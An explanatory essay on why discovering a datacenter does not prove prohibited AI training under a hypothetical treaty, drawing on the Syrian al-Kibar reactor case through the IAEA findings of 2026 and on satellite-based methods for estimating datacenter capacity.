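# Why discovering a datacenter does not prove prohibited AI training

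## What a treaty verifier has to prove

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. It has a long history in nuclear and chemical disarmament but almost none in artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers have proposed treaties that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Breaking such a treaty would take thousands of specialized chips and somewhere to house them, so inspectors and intelligence agencies would look for datacenters, the buildings that hold large numbers of computers together with their power supply and cooling. Finding one that a state had never mentioned would be important, but it would not prove that anyone had trained a prohibited model there, because companies and scientists use the same kind of building for lawful work.

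No treaty limiting AI training is in force. At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree*), but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that month (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

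Pressure for verifiable limits on AI development has nonetheless grown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a plan for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The plan's last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

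### Training, inference and compute

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights. The developer's software gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, such as answers or code, without changing its weights. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and AI chips are processors that do many such multiplications at once. The same chips can therefore do training, inference, and many scientific simulations. A workload is whatever a set of chips is computing at a given time.

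The unit of measurement is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and a simple product gives it:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running

Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, measured by the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the low numerical precision common in AI work. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days, and a tenth of that in nine days.

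A compute threshold is an amount of computation ("compute") or chip capacity above which a treaty forbids or regulates an activity. For example, the draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit training by total FLOP and check the limit by tracking chips. Compute is attractive to regulate because it leaves more physical traces than any other input to a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas the hardware for a large training run is bulky and countable. It also notes that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

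The verifier is the inspectorate or treaty partner that judges whether a state, called the inspected state, has kept its obligations. Under most proposals, the inspected state would first report its large datacenters, which are then called declared facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into two tasks. The verifier must check that the declared work is allowed and took place as described. It must also check that there is no undeclared work, either inside a declared facility or in a datacenter the state did not report. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, because looking for anything smaller would intrude on ordinary computing.

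Discovering a secret datacenter accomplishes one part of the second task. Baker and colleagues warn of a "large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used", and getting from one to the other takes several steps.

### Four claims in one discovery

An official who announces that a rival has been caught with a hidden datacenter may be asserting any or all of the following:

1. Existence: there is a datacenter at this place.
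2. Capability: it holds chips able to carry out a prohibited training run.
3. Use: those chips did carry one out.
4. Breach: the state is responsible, and the act broke a rule in force.

An image can show that a datacenter exists, because few other buildings look like a long hall with rows of cooling equipment and its own electrical substation. A series of dated images can also show when construction began and ended.

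The overhead image gives only indirect evidence of capability. Floor area and power supply limit how many chips the building could hold, but they do not show that the chips have arrived or that the racks contain AI chips rather than ordinary processors. For this reason, Baker and colleagues distinguish the datacenter, which is the facility visible in the image, from the cluster, which is the computing equipment inside it.

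A photograph of a datacenter gives evidence about the number of chips, but not about the other terms in the product above. Even a complete set of figures would give only the amount of computation, not whether it adjusted a model's weights or answered customers' questions. One hall could be training a model while another with identical equipment serves customers. A training run may also have ended months before anyone noticed the building. By then the trained model is a file that someone can copy elsewhere, and the hall can move on to other work without looking any different. A developer could also split one large run among several sites, so that no single datacenter did enough computing to cross the threshold.

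Whether a state has breached the treaty is a question of both fact and law. The factual question is who was behind the training run. A datacenter's owner, its operator and the customer renting its chips may be three different parties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent capacity in another country, so the state where the datacenter is located may not be the state that ordered the work. Baker and colleagues list as an open difficulty how to tell whether a government was behind a company's violation. They suggest reporting duties as a partial answer, because a government is better placed than a foreign verifier to notice a violation on its own territory, and its failure to report one would point toward complicity.

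The verifier also has to prove that the training run violated the treaty. A run that finished before the treaty took effect did not violate it, and neither did one that stopped just under the threshold. A treaty could make the verifier's task shorter by making it a violation to leave a large datacenter undeclared, whatever its chips were doing.

### Distinguishability and integration

Finding an object reveals more about its use for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, offers a systematic account of why. They observe that nearly every technology is dual use, meaning that it has both permitted and prohibited uses, so the label cannot explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. They explain the difference with two other variables.

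Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell the prohibited use of a technology from its permitted uses. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes: whether the military and civilian versions differ physically, whether states develop them differently, whether states deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a verifier needs to see more before reaching a conclusion.

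Integration is how widely a technology is used within the armed forces and across the civilian economy. It is high for technologies with many uses and a low cost per unit. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector would learn about things the treaty doesn't cover, and the more reluctant the inspected state will be to allow inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe rated twenty-four technologies on both scales, some separately for different periods. The table shows three of their ratings and an assessment of AI datacenters by the same criteria. They did not rate datacenters themselves.

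| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | What states have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | High | Low | Limits, with a mix of verification measures |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Low | Low in the military, high in civilian life | A ban without a verification protocol |
| Nuclear technology since 1945 | Low | Low | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| AI datacenters | Low as to use | High in both | No limit on training |

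Rockets gained their high rating only gradually. By 1962 American intelligence had located the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet space program and missile force shared boosters and launch sites, so finding a site did little to show which program it served. In 1964 the United States proposed a missile freeze with on-site inspections of both programs, but the Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. Over the following years, space launchers grew larger and kept flying from well-known above-ground sites, while missiles moved into hardened underground silos on isolated ranges. By the arms talks of the 1970s, the United States had stopped demanding inspections. Other scholars credit better satellites for this change. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped with monitoring, but they point to a 1971 intelligence estimate in which analysts based their confidence on physical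 differences between the rockets. A photograph of a silo nearly establishes its purpose, because a civilian space program has no need of one.

The fermenter, a tank for growing microorganisms, is at the other end. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, compares it with the silo to illustrate Vaynman and Volpe's argument that the same vessel may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector might not be able to tell which without a sample, and the surrounding plant may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley does not blame the technology alone for the lack of a standing inspection system under the Biological Weapons Convention, since negotiators also disagreed over export controls, commercial confidentiality and defensive research.

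A reactor that makes plutonium is harder to classify. Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology low on distinguishability because civilian and military programs use the same sorts of plant until a late stage. They quote a 1967 memorandum in which an American official wrote that one could often find nuclear facilities from outside, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". The same could be said of datacenters. Yet a rating for all nuclear technology doesn't capture the variation among individual plants. A reactor's design determines much of what it can be used for, and the one at al-Kibar in Syria had a design with almost no civilian explanation, so it is far closer to the silo than the general rating suggests. Integration is low in either case, because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy and have few uses. Vaynman and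 Volpe think this is why states were willing to admit inspectors to them.

Daley writes that an AI datacenter "sits uneasily between the cases". Physically it resembles the silo, because it is large, fixed in place, and dependent on a lot of power and a supply chain with few manufacturers. In its use it resembles the fermenter, and none of the four attributes helps a verifier tell permitted work from prohibited work. Both kinds of work use the same chips, bought from the same suppliers and housed on the same kinds of site. A hall for large training runs does need faster links between its chips than one meant only for inference, but those links are indoors, and a hall that has them can also serve customers. Conversion helps the verifier least, because an operator can switch a cluster from inference to training by loading different software, whereas converting a civilian shipyard to build warships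 takes long enough for someone to notice.

Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an observer can tell military from civilian activity, but a limit on training would instead distinguish runs above the threshold from all others. A purely commercial run could exceed that threshold. Knowing whether a datacenter belongs to an ordinary software company or an army would therefore not show whether it had violated the limit.

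Civilian and military uses of AI computing are highly integrated. As Daley observes, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so an inspector checking one workload could learn about the others.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, which contains technologies that score low on distinguishability and high on integration. This forecast deserves some weight, but less than their historical findings, because it is an extrapolation from data that leave out components such as microprocessors. It also concerns military applications of AI, whose purpose they expect to be hidden in source code. Large-scale training, however, needs thousands of chips in known kinds of building, so a verifier of a training limit would have a much better chance of establishing existence, and a fair part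 of capability, than the dead zone implies. Their pessimism about use still applies almost fully to anyone looking from outside.

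## What the reactor at al-Kibar proved, and when

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates River in eastern Syria, at a place that American officials called al-Kibar. The building contained an unfinished nuclear reactor that Syria had never reported to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. A secret reactor is close to the best case for a verifier, yet satellite images alone did not show what the building was. American analysts recognized the reactor only after they obtained photographs from inside the building, and IAEA inspectors did not see its fuel until August 2026.

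### How the reactor would have made plutonium

The reactor was gas-cooled and graphite-moderated. It would have run on natural uranium, which is about 0.7 percent uranium-235 and almost all the rest uranium-238. When a slow neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, releasing heat and two or three fast neutrons. The reaction keeps going if, on average, one of those neutrons splits another uranium-235 nucleus, which a neutron is much more likely to do once it has slowed down.

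The material that slows the neutrons is called the moderator. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to moderate a reactor running on natural uranium, which is why most power reactors need enriched fuel, with a higher share of uranium-235. Pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, so a large enough stack of it, with fuel rods in channels and carbon dioxide gas flowing through to carry off the heat, can sustain the reaction in natural uranium.

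Some of the neutrons enter uranium-238 nuclei instead, and these turn into plutonium through two radioactive decays:

uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

Half of the uranium-239 decays in about 23 minutes, and half of the neptunium-239 in a little over two days. The yield of plutonium depends mainly on how much heat the reactor produces. A reactor of this type makes slightly less than one gram for each megawatt of heat that it sustains for a day. American officials thought the Syrian reactor was about the size of its North Korean counterpart, which produces some 25 megawatts of heat. In a year with 300 days of operation, it would have made roughly this much:

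25 megawatts × 300 days × 0.9 grams ≈ 6.8 kilograms

That fits the estimate of enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year in *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a chronology from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit.

The design suits a weapons program because it needs no enrichment plant, as Crail pointed out in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Its operator can also take the fuel out early. Fuel left in a reactor for a long time accumulates plutonium-240, which makes a bomb harder to design, so a weapons program wants short runs, whereas a power company wants as much heat as it can get from each rod. The plutonium is inside highly radioactive fuel, which a reprocessing plant has to dissolve to extract it. A complete route to a bomb therefore needs a factory to make the fuel and a reprocessing plant, as well as the reactor.

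The reactor type did not by itself rule out a civilian purpose. Britain's Calder Hall, the first plant of this design, supplied electricity to the public grid as well as plutonium to the British weapons program. Al-Kibar was hard to explain as a civilian project because it had this type of reactor but lacked the equipment a civilian owner would have needed.

### From an unexplained building to a reactor

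The American investigation began with contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians. At the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), held on April 24, intelligence officials told reporters that the two groups had probably started working together as early as 1997. By 2003 analysts thought the contacts were probably nuclear, because of who was taking part, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. They searched satellite images and found a large unidentified building there, in a remote spot near the river.

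The building's exterior was already complete, and the only good older images showed it looking much the same, so analysts had missed the stage of construction when a reactor is easiest to recognize. One official told the reporters that it was hard to tell the building's purpose by looking at it. It had no massive electrical supply, no large ventilation system and, most importantly, no visible cooling system. Syria had also disguised the building with thin curtain walls and a light roof that changed its outline, and an earth mound blocked the view from the bottom of the canyon. The pipes from the Euphrates led to an underground tank.

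For a year or more, American intelligence knew of suspicious visitors and knew where the building was. But the building had no obvious function, and this evidence did not establish what it could do.

Dozens of photographs arrived in the spring of 2007, taken with handheld cameras inside and outside the building at different stages of construction. One showed a steel liner covered in small cooling-water pipes, before workers installed it in a reinforced concrete vessel. Others showed the vertical tubes in the top of the vessel for inserting control rods and fuel.

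The officials then had to establish that the photographs came from this building, so they compared windows, doors and holes in the walls with the overhead images. In one case they followed the view from a crawlspace to a wall, along a ventilation duct and out through a window, then found the same duct coming out of the same window in a satellite image. They would not tell reporters who took the photographs or how the United States acquired them.

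The interior closely resembled North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, with a similar pattern of tubes in the top of the vessel, and so did the exterior before the builders added the false walls. According to the officials, only North Korea had built reactors of this kind in the previous 35 years. A reporter objected that the Calder Hall design had been available for decades, so Syria might have copied it without help. That was a fair objection to using the resemblance as evidence of North Korean involvement, but it did not weaken the case that the building was a reactor. The officials answered it with other evidence of North Korean involvement, including repeated visits by senior staff from Yongbyon and a cargo shipment from North Korea in 2006, probably to al-Kibar.

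Syria unintentionally provided a further check. On October 10, 2007, five weeks after the air strike, it blew up the building's remains. The explosion stripped away the light outer structure and exposed the heavy concrete to satellites. The vessel and the shielded rooms for heat exchangers stood where a computer model based on the photographs had placed them. A forger would have had to know the real building's layout to produce such photographs. By the end of the month, Syria had covered the site with earth.

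The interior photographs were so informative because hardly anything except a reactor has a steel-lined concrete vessel with a grid of control-rod tubes in its top. Photographs from inside a datacenter might show the make of the chips, which would help establish its computing capability but not what it was used for.

### The civilian explanations

Some innocent explanations implied that the building was not a reactor. An oil-fired power plant would have needed fuel storage and turbines, and the site had neither. An irrigation or water-treatment station would have needed pipes to carry water to its users, but U.S. government analysts saw a supply line from the Euphrates and a separate line that would return hot water to the river.

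A reactor could still have had a peaceful purpose, most obviously generating electricity. The analysts found no power lines leaving the building and none of the switching equipment that connects a generator to a grid. Syria could have added these later, but once the pump house and pipeline were externally complete in early August 2007, officials thought the reactor could start without any more visible construction. It is not plausible that a power station would be ready to start with no connection to a grid.

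The officials' only argument against a research purpose was that the reactor was less suitable for research than the facilities Syria had already made public. Crail noticed at the time that they were less specific on this point than on electricity. Those facilities included a research reactor from China, so Syria already had somewhere to train staff and run experiments. It may still have wanted a second, larger research reactor, but this design would have been an odd choice, and a research purpose would not explain the disguise.

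The Bush administration also treated the disguise and the demolition as evidence of the reactor's purpose, saying in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that the cover-up had reinforced its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful activities. Concealment is weaker evidence than the missing power lines, because a government might hide any military building from its enemies, and one that had just lost a building to an Israeli air strike had several reasons to keep quiet about it.

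Analysts could infer the purpose of the al-Kibar reactor by elimination because a reactor has few possible uses. It produces heat, which can generate electricity, neutrons, which can be used for research, and plutonium. Power generation and research each need equipment that an analyst can look for. Analysts could largely rule out both at al-Kibar, which left plutonium production.

### What American intelligence did not know

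The officials had reported four conclusions to President George W. Bush, and they attached a level of confidence to each.

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear activities for about a decade | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher after the strike |
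| The reactor's purpose was to supply a nuclear weapons program | Low |

The last row puzzled reporters, because the same officials had just said they could see no other use for the reactor. One official explained that the levels described how much evidence supported a conclusion. He and his colleagues believed the plutonium was for weapons and had told the president so. But they had inferred this from the lack of alternatives and from the cost and political risk Syria had accepted, and they had not detected the other parts of a weapons program.

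The most obvious gap was reprocessing. Yongbyon has a reprocessing plant beside its reactor, but the officials knew of none in the al-Kibar region. When a reporter suggested that the project made no sense without one, an official agreed. The officials also did not know where the uranium fuel would come from. Crail noted that Syria had done some work on extracting uranium from phosphates, but had not got beyond the laboratory. American intelligence could therefore identify the reactor, the middle step toward a bomb, but not the fuel supply before it or the reprocessing after it.

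The officials had also considered whether North Korea was building the reactor to move its own plutonium production abroad. They concluded that Syria was the intended owner and that North Korea was building it for cash.

### Syria's denial and Robert Kelley's doubts

Syria denied that the building was nuclear. A few days after the briefing, President Bashar al-Assad told a Qatari newspaper that it was "a military site under construction". This was also a legal defense, because Syria would have had no duty to declare a non-nuclear military building, such as a missile facility, to the IAEA. According to NTI, Syria reminded its accusers of US claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Those claims were a good reason to ask for independent confirmation, but they were not evidence about the building.

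The most detailed technical criticism came from Robert Kelley, a fellow at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The IAEA had concluded that a pump house on the Euphrates could supply enough water to cool a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat. Kelley (2015), in *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site*, objected that the pump house stood about 60 meters below the building with no reservoir in between, so a power failure would have stopped the cooling immediately and might have melted the reactor. The pumps would also have sent silt and debris into the heat exchangers. The pump house had no fence, although it stood 25 meters from a public highway.

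Kelley had found a better candidate, a water-treatment plant in the desert, in satellite images from 2004. It had settling ponds and reservoirs about 50 meters above the bombed building, so that water could keep flowing downhill during a power cut. He thought Syria had built the plant to serve that building.

Much of this criticism concerns the quality of the cooling system, but a reactor can have dangerous cooling. Kelley acknowledged that the treatment plant might have served a reactor. His discovery also cast doubt on Syria's statement to the IAEA that the site did not have enough treated water for one.

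Kelley's remarks about the IAEA's samples were harder to answer. Inspectors had found very few particles of graphite, although the destruction of a graphite reactor should have scattered tons of it. Syria's removal of debris might account for some of the missing graphite. None of the concrete samples contained barite, a radiation-blocking mineral that the agency suspected Syria of buying for shielding. The evidence did not support Kelley's claim that the graphite was too impure for a reactor, because the IAEA had reported that the particles were too small to test for purity. He also wrote, seven years after the briefing, that American intelligence had only low confidence that the building was a reactor. The officials had expressed high confidence in the reactor and low confidence in the weapons program.

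### The IAEA's case, 2008 to 2011

IAEA inspectors never had a chance to see the building intact. The agency examined satellite images in October 2007 without reaching a conclusion, and the United States shared its intelligence only on April 24, 2008, more than seven months after the strike. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, criticized both the delay and the bombing because verifying such allegations was the IAEA's job.

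Syria admitted IAEA inspectors to the site once, on June 23, 2008. By then it had bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the reactor's remains and put up a new building on top. The inspectors still collected samples containing a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli munitions. Uranium munitions normally contain depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and in February 2009 the IAEA reported that the particles' characteristics made Syria's explanation unlikely.

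The particles showed that processed uranium had been at a site Syria called non-nuclear. This made Syria's account less credible, but it did not prove that the building was a reactor or fully confirm the American account. The particles also survived demolition and burial, and a verifier of AI training could not count on evidence that durable.

The IAEA asked to return to al-Kibar, see the debris, and visit three other places it suspected were connected to the reactor. Syria refused, saying that the destroyed building was a conventional military one. Under its safeguards agreement, Syria had agreed to declare its nuclear material and facilities and open them to inspection. The agency replied that the agreement did not exempt military locations. From August 2009, Syria did not answer the agency's letters about the site. The IAEA did not base its conclusion on Syria's refusal alone.

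On May 24, 2011, the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. According to NTI, it based this conclusion on the building's dimensions in ground and satellite photographs, the layout of the site and its pumping facilities, the uranium particles, and the inconsistencies in Syria's explanation.

Sixteen days later, on June 9, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors turned that assessment into a legal finding. In its resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the Board found that Syria's "undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor" and "failure to provide design information" breached Articles 41 and 42 of the safeguards agreement and constituted non-compliance. The preamble repeats the agency's "very likely", but the finding itself is unqualified.

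Under the rule in force, Syria owed the IAEA design information well before construction began, so it had broken the rule years before anyone could have loaded fuel. The Board therefore did not need to find that Syria had produced plutonium, which was impossible because the reactor had never operated. The Board also did not find that Syria had a weapons program. Its doubts about whether Syria's nuclear activities were exclusively peaceful appear in the preamble, as a cause for concern.

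Al-Kibar thus required proof of only three of the four claims that an accuser might make about a hidden datacenter. Nobody had to prove the fourth, which concerns use, and nobody would have to under an AI treaty that made it a violation to leave a large datacenter undeclared.

The Board reported Syria to the UN Security Council, but this did not get the inspectors back in. The Islamic State controlled the site from 2015 to 2017, during the civil war. Israel publicly admitted the air strike in 2018.

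### What the inspectors found in 2024 to 2026

In 2024, inspectors took samples at the three locations they had been asking to see. Assad fell that December, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted the IAEA unrestricted access. The agency reported the results of the 2024 sampling in September 2025. Shetty (2025) recounts in *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* that one of the three locations had yielded a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in turning mined uranium into reactor fuel. This was the first physical sign of the fuel supply that American intelligence had been unable to find.

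A much larger discovery followed when Syria's new government told the IAEA, in a letter of July 17, 2026, about a site that Syria had never declared. Before inspectors visited, a US official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that nuclear material from the al-Kibar project included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, went to the site with a team of inspectors on August 18. He later said that they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, and that they found boxes "scattered all over the place".

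The inspectors verified that the boxes held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, a form closer to use in a reactor than yellowcake. Syria had made 55 tonnes of it into fuel rods on its own territory, according to Murphy (2026) in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. The rest was scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Years earlier, outside analysts had alleged that Syria was holding about 50 tonnes of natural uranium. Their estimate was close, but they could not establish where the uranium was.

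Metal rods of unenriched uranium are strong evidence because they suit few reactors. Most power reactors use enriched uranium oxide, but a gas-cooled graphite reactor like the one at Yongbyon uses unenriched metal. A country that makes 55 tonnes of this fuel intends it for a reactor.

Syria and the IAEA had begun to excavate at al-Kibar itself. Inspectors visited on August 29, 2026, and confirmed that the cooling infrastructure being unearthed was consistent with that of a nuclear reactor. This partly answers Kelley, who had doubted the agency's account of the cooling but not that the building had a substantial water supply. It is unclear from the public accounts which of the two water sources would have cooled the reactor.

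The Associated Press' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* also reports what the IAEA said the three related locations were for. The agency connected one with converting uranium or fabricating fuel, another with storing construction material, and the third, also used for storage, with "planned reprocessing activities". The reference to reprocessing bears directly on the gap that had kept American confidence low in 2008. It points to an intention to separate plutonium, although a plan to reprocess is far less than a reprocessing plant. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other places they visited on August 19, but were still waiting for the results of environmental samples.

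The IAEA now had enough evidence to establish that the former government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store. News agencies differed over how firmly it had identified the reactor. Murphy reported on September 1 that the agency had confirmed the bombed site was a reactor, while Reuters' *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026), eight days later, said it had confirmed that this was "very likely". The difference matters little given the 55 tonnes of fuel, and governments no longer treated the point as open. Farrey (2026) told the Board on behalf of the United Kingdom, in *Syria*, that "we now know" that the Assad regime had built an undeclared reactor.

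The reactor's purpose still had to be inferred. On September 7 Grossi told reporters that its configuration and technical features made it "very efficient in the production of fissile material" for direct use in nuclear weapons, and that it had been almost complete. He also cautioned that "intentions cannot be judged", as Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. He had been bolder before the fuel was discovered. The Associated Press' *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site*, from September 2025, reports him giving the agency's judgment that some Syrian activities were "probably related to nuclear weapons". His later statement distinguishes more carefully between what the reactor could do and what its owners meant to do with it, even though the physical evidence had grown stronger.

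Some of the story is still unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that had followed the case since 2007, complained that the IAEA's findings did not reveal the full extent of the reprocessing project or of North Korea's help (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). Grossi said he had no current mandate to investigate the North Korean connection. Britain wanted to know where the uranium had come from.

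Confirmation on this scale took 19 years and depended on a change of government. The old authorities had demolished the building, buried the site and kept inspectors away from the fuel. The new government led inspectors to the fuel and supplied the accounting reports and design information that Syria had owed. On September 9, 2026, the Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance and terminated the 2011 resolution. It also encouraged Syria to continue the excavation.

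## What a datacenter's size and power supply can establish

A big datacenter needs a large electrical supply to run its chips and a cooling system to remove the heat, since chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat. This equipment can rarely be hidden. By contrast, American analysts had trouble identifying the building at al-Kibar from above partly because it had no visible cooling system and no large electrical supply. By measuring a datacenter's power and cooling equipment, an analyst can estimate how many chips the site could run, and from that how much they could compute in a given time. But a datacenter that trains models needs the same kind of equipment as one that serves customers, because chips give off heat whatever they are computing.

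### What an image shows

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public catalog of large AI datacenters. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a factory or warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation nearby. The halls themselves are plain boxes with flat roofs. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a study by a trained imagery analyst. Most of these features are recognizable at a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel, although counting the fans on a cooling unit takes about 30 centimeters. However, in hot countries the substation may be indoors, and so may some types of chiller.

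A series of images also shows how quickly a site is growing. The Federation's analyst followed a 100-megawatt datacenter that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. A verifier with such images would not have to rely on the owner to learn when a datacenter could start work.

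Aerial photographs exposed a broken rule at Colossus, xAI's datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee. The company could get permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 there. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. The photographs were sufficient evidence because the permits limited the number of turbines, and turbines stand outdoors. A limit on training would apply to computation inside the chips, which photographs can't show.

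Thermal images can help show whether a finished site is running. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that maps heat at up to 3.5 meters per pixel, which should be fine enough to distinguish a hot roof from a cold one. DataCentreNews UK described a thermal image of a Texas site that was a cryptocurrency mine, which gives off heat like any other building full of running computers.

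### How small a datacenter can be and still stand out

These examples concern places that somebody already knew about. Epoch AI finds most of its sites through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, then looks for them in images. For example, its researchers read that Amazon had datacenters somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts who found al-Kibar also knew which region to search. According to the Federation's study, satellite imagery is poorly suited to finding datacenters from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic.

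The best public evidence for a more optimistic view comes from Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier, a program that recognizes datacenters in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that it found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

People often rely on this result more than four misses can justify. The sample had no datacenter between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier could begin to fail anywhere in that range. A perfect score on known datacenters also doesn't show how well the program would search a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms among ordinary buildings would produce a long list of places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may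 be able to do better.

They do give a physical reason for a limit of about that size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt datacenter fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An array of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to notice. As the table shows, datacenters too small to justify a tower use the same cooling equipment as nearby buildings. The counts in the last column come from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the datacenter industry, except the middle one, which Koopmanschap and Barten inferred from the other two.

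| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Datacenters at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

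Electricity records alone may not identify a datacenter, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also draw a high and fairly steady load day and night. The verifier would also need the local utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records.

All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the datacenter. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a verifier can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues expect datacenters that are underwater, or otherwise hidden and under tight security, to be hard to find. They recommend combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. Sales data give a very loose upper bound on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's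 roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. A cluster of that size would rival the largest datacenter now operating.

### From cooling fans to chips

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its capacity from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI measured how the capacity of hundreds of commercial cooling products varies with features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then works in two steps:

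IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers rather than the cooling and lighting. The overheads account for heat from other sources and for the processors, memory and networking around each AI chip.

A datacenter's cooling capacity can be estimated accurately from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed almost the same figure. Epoch AI expects its estimates of datacenters' IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

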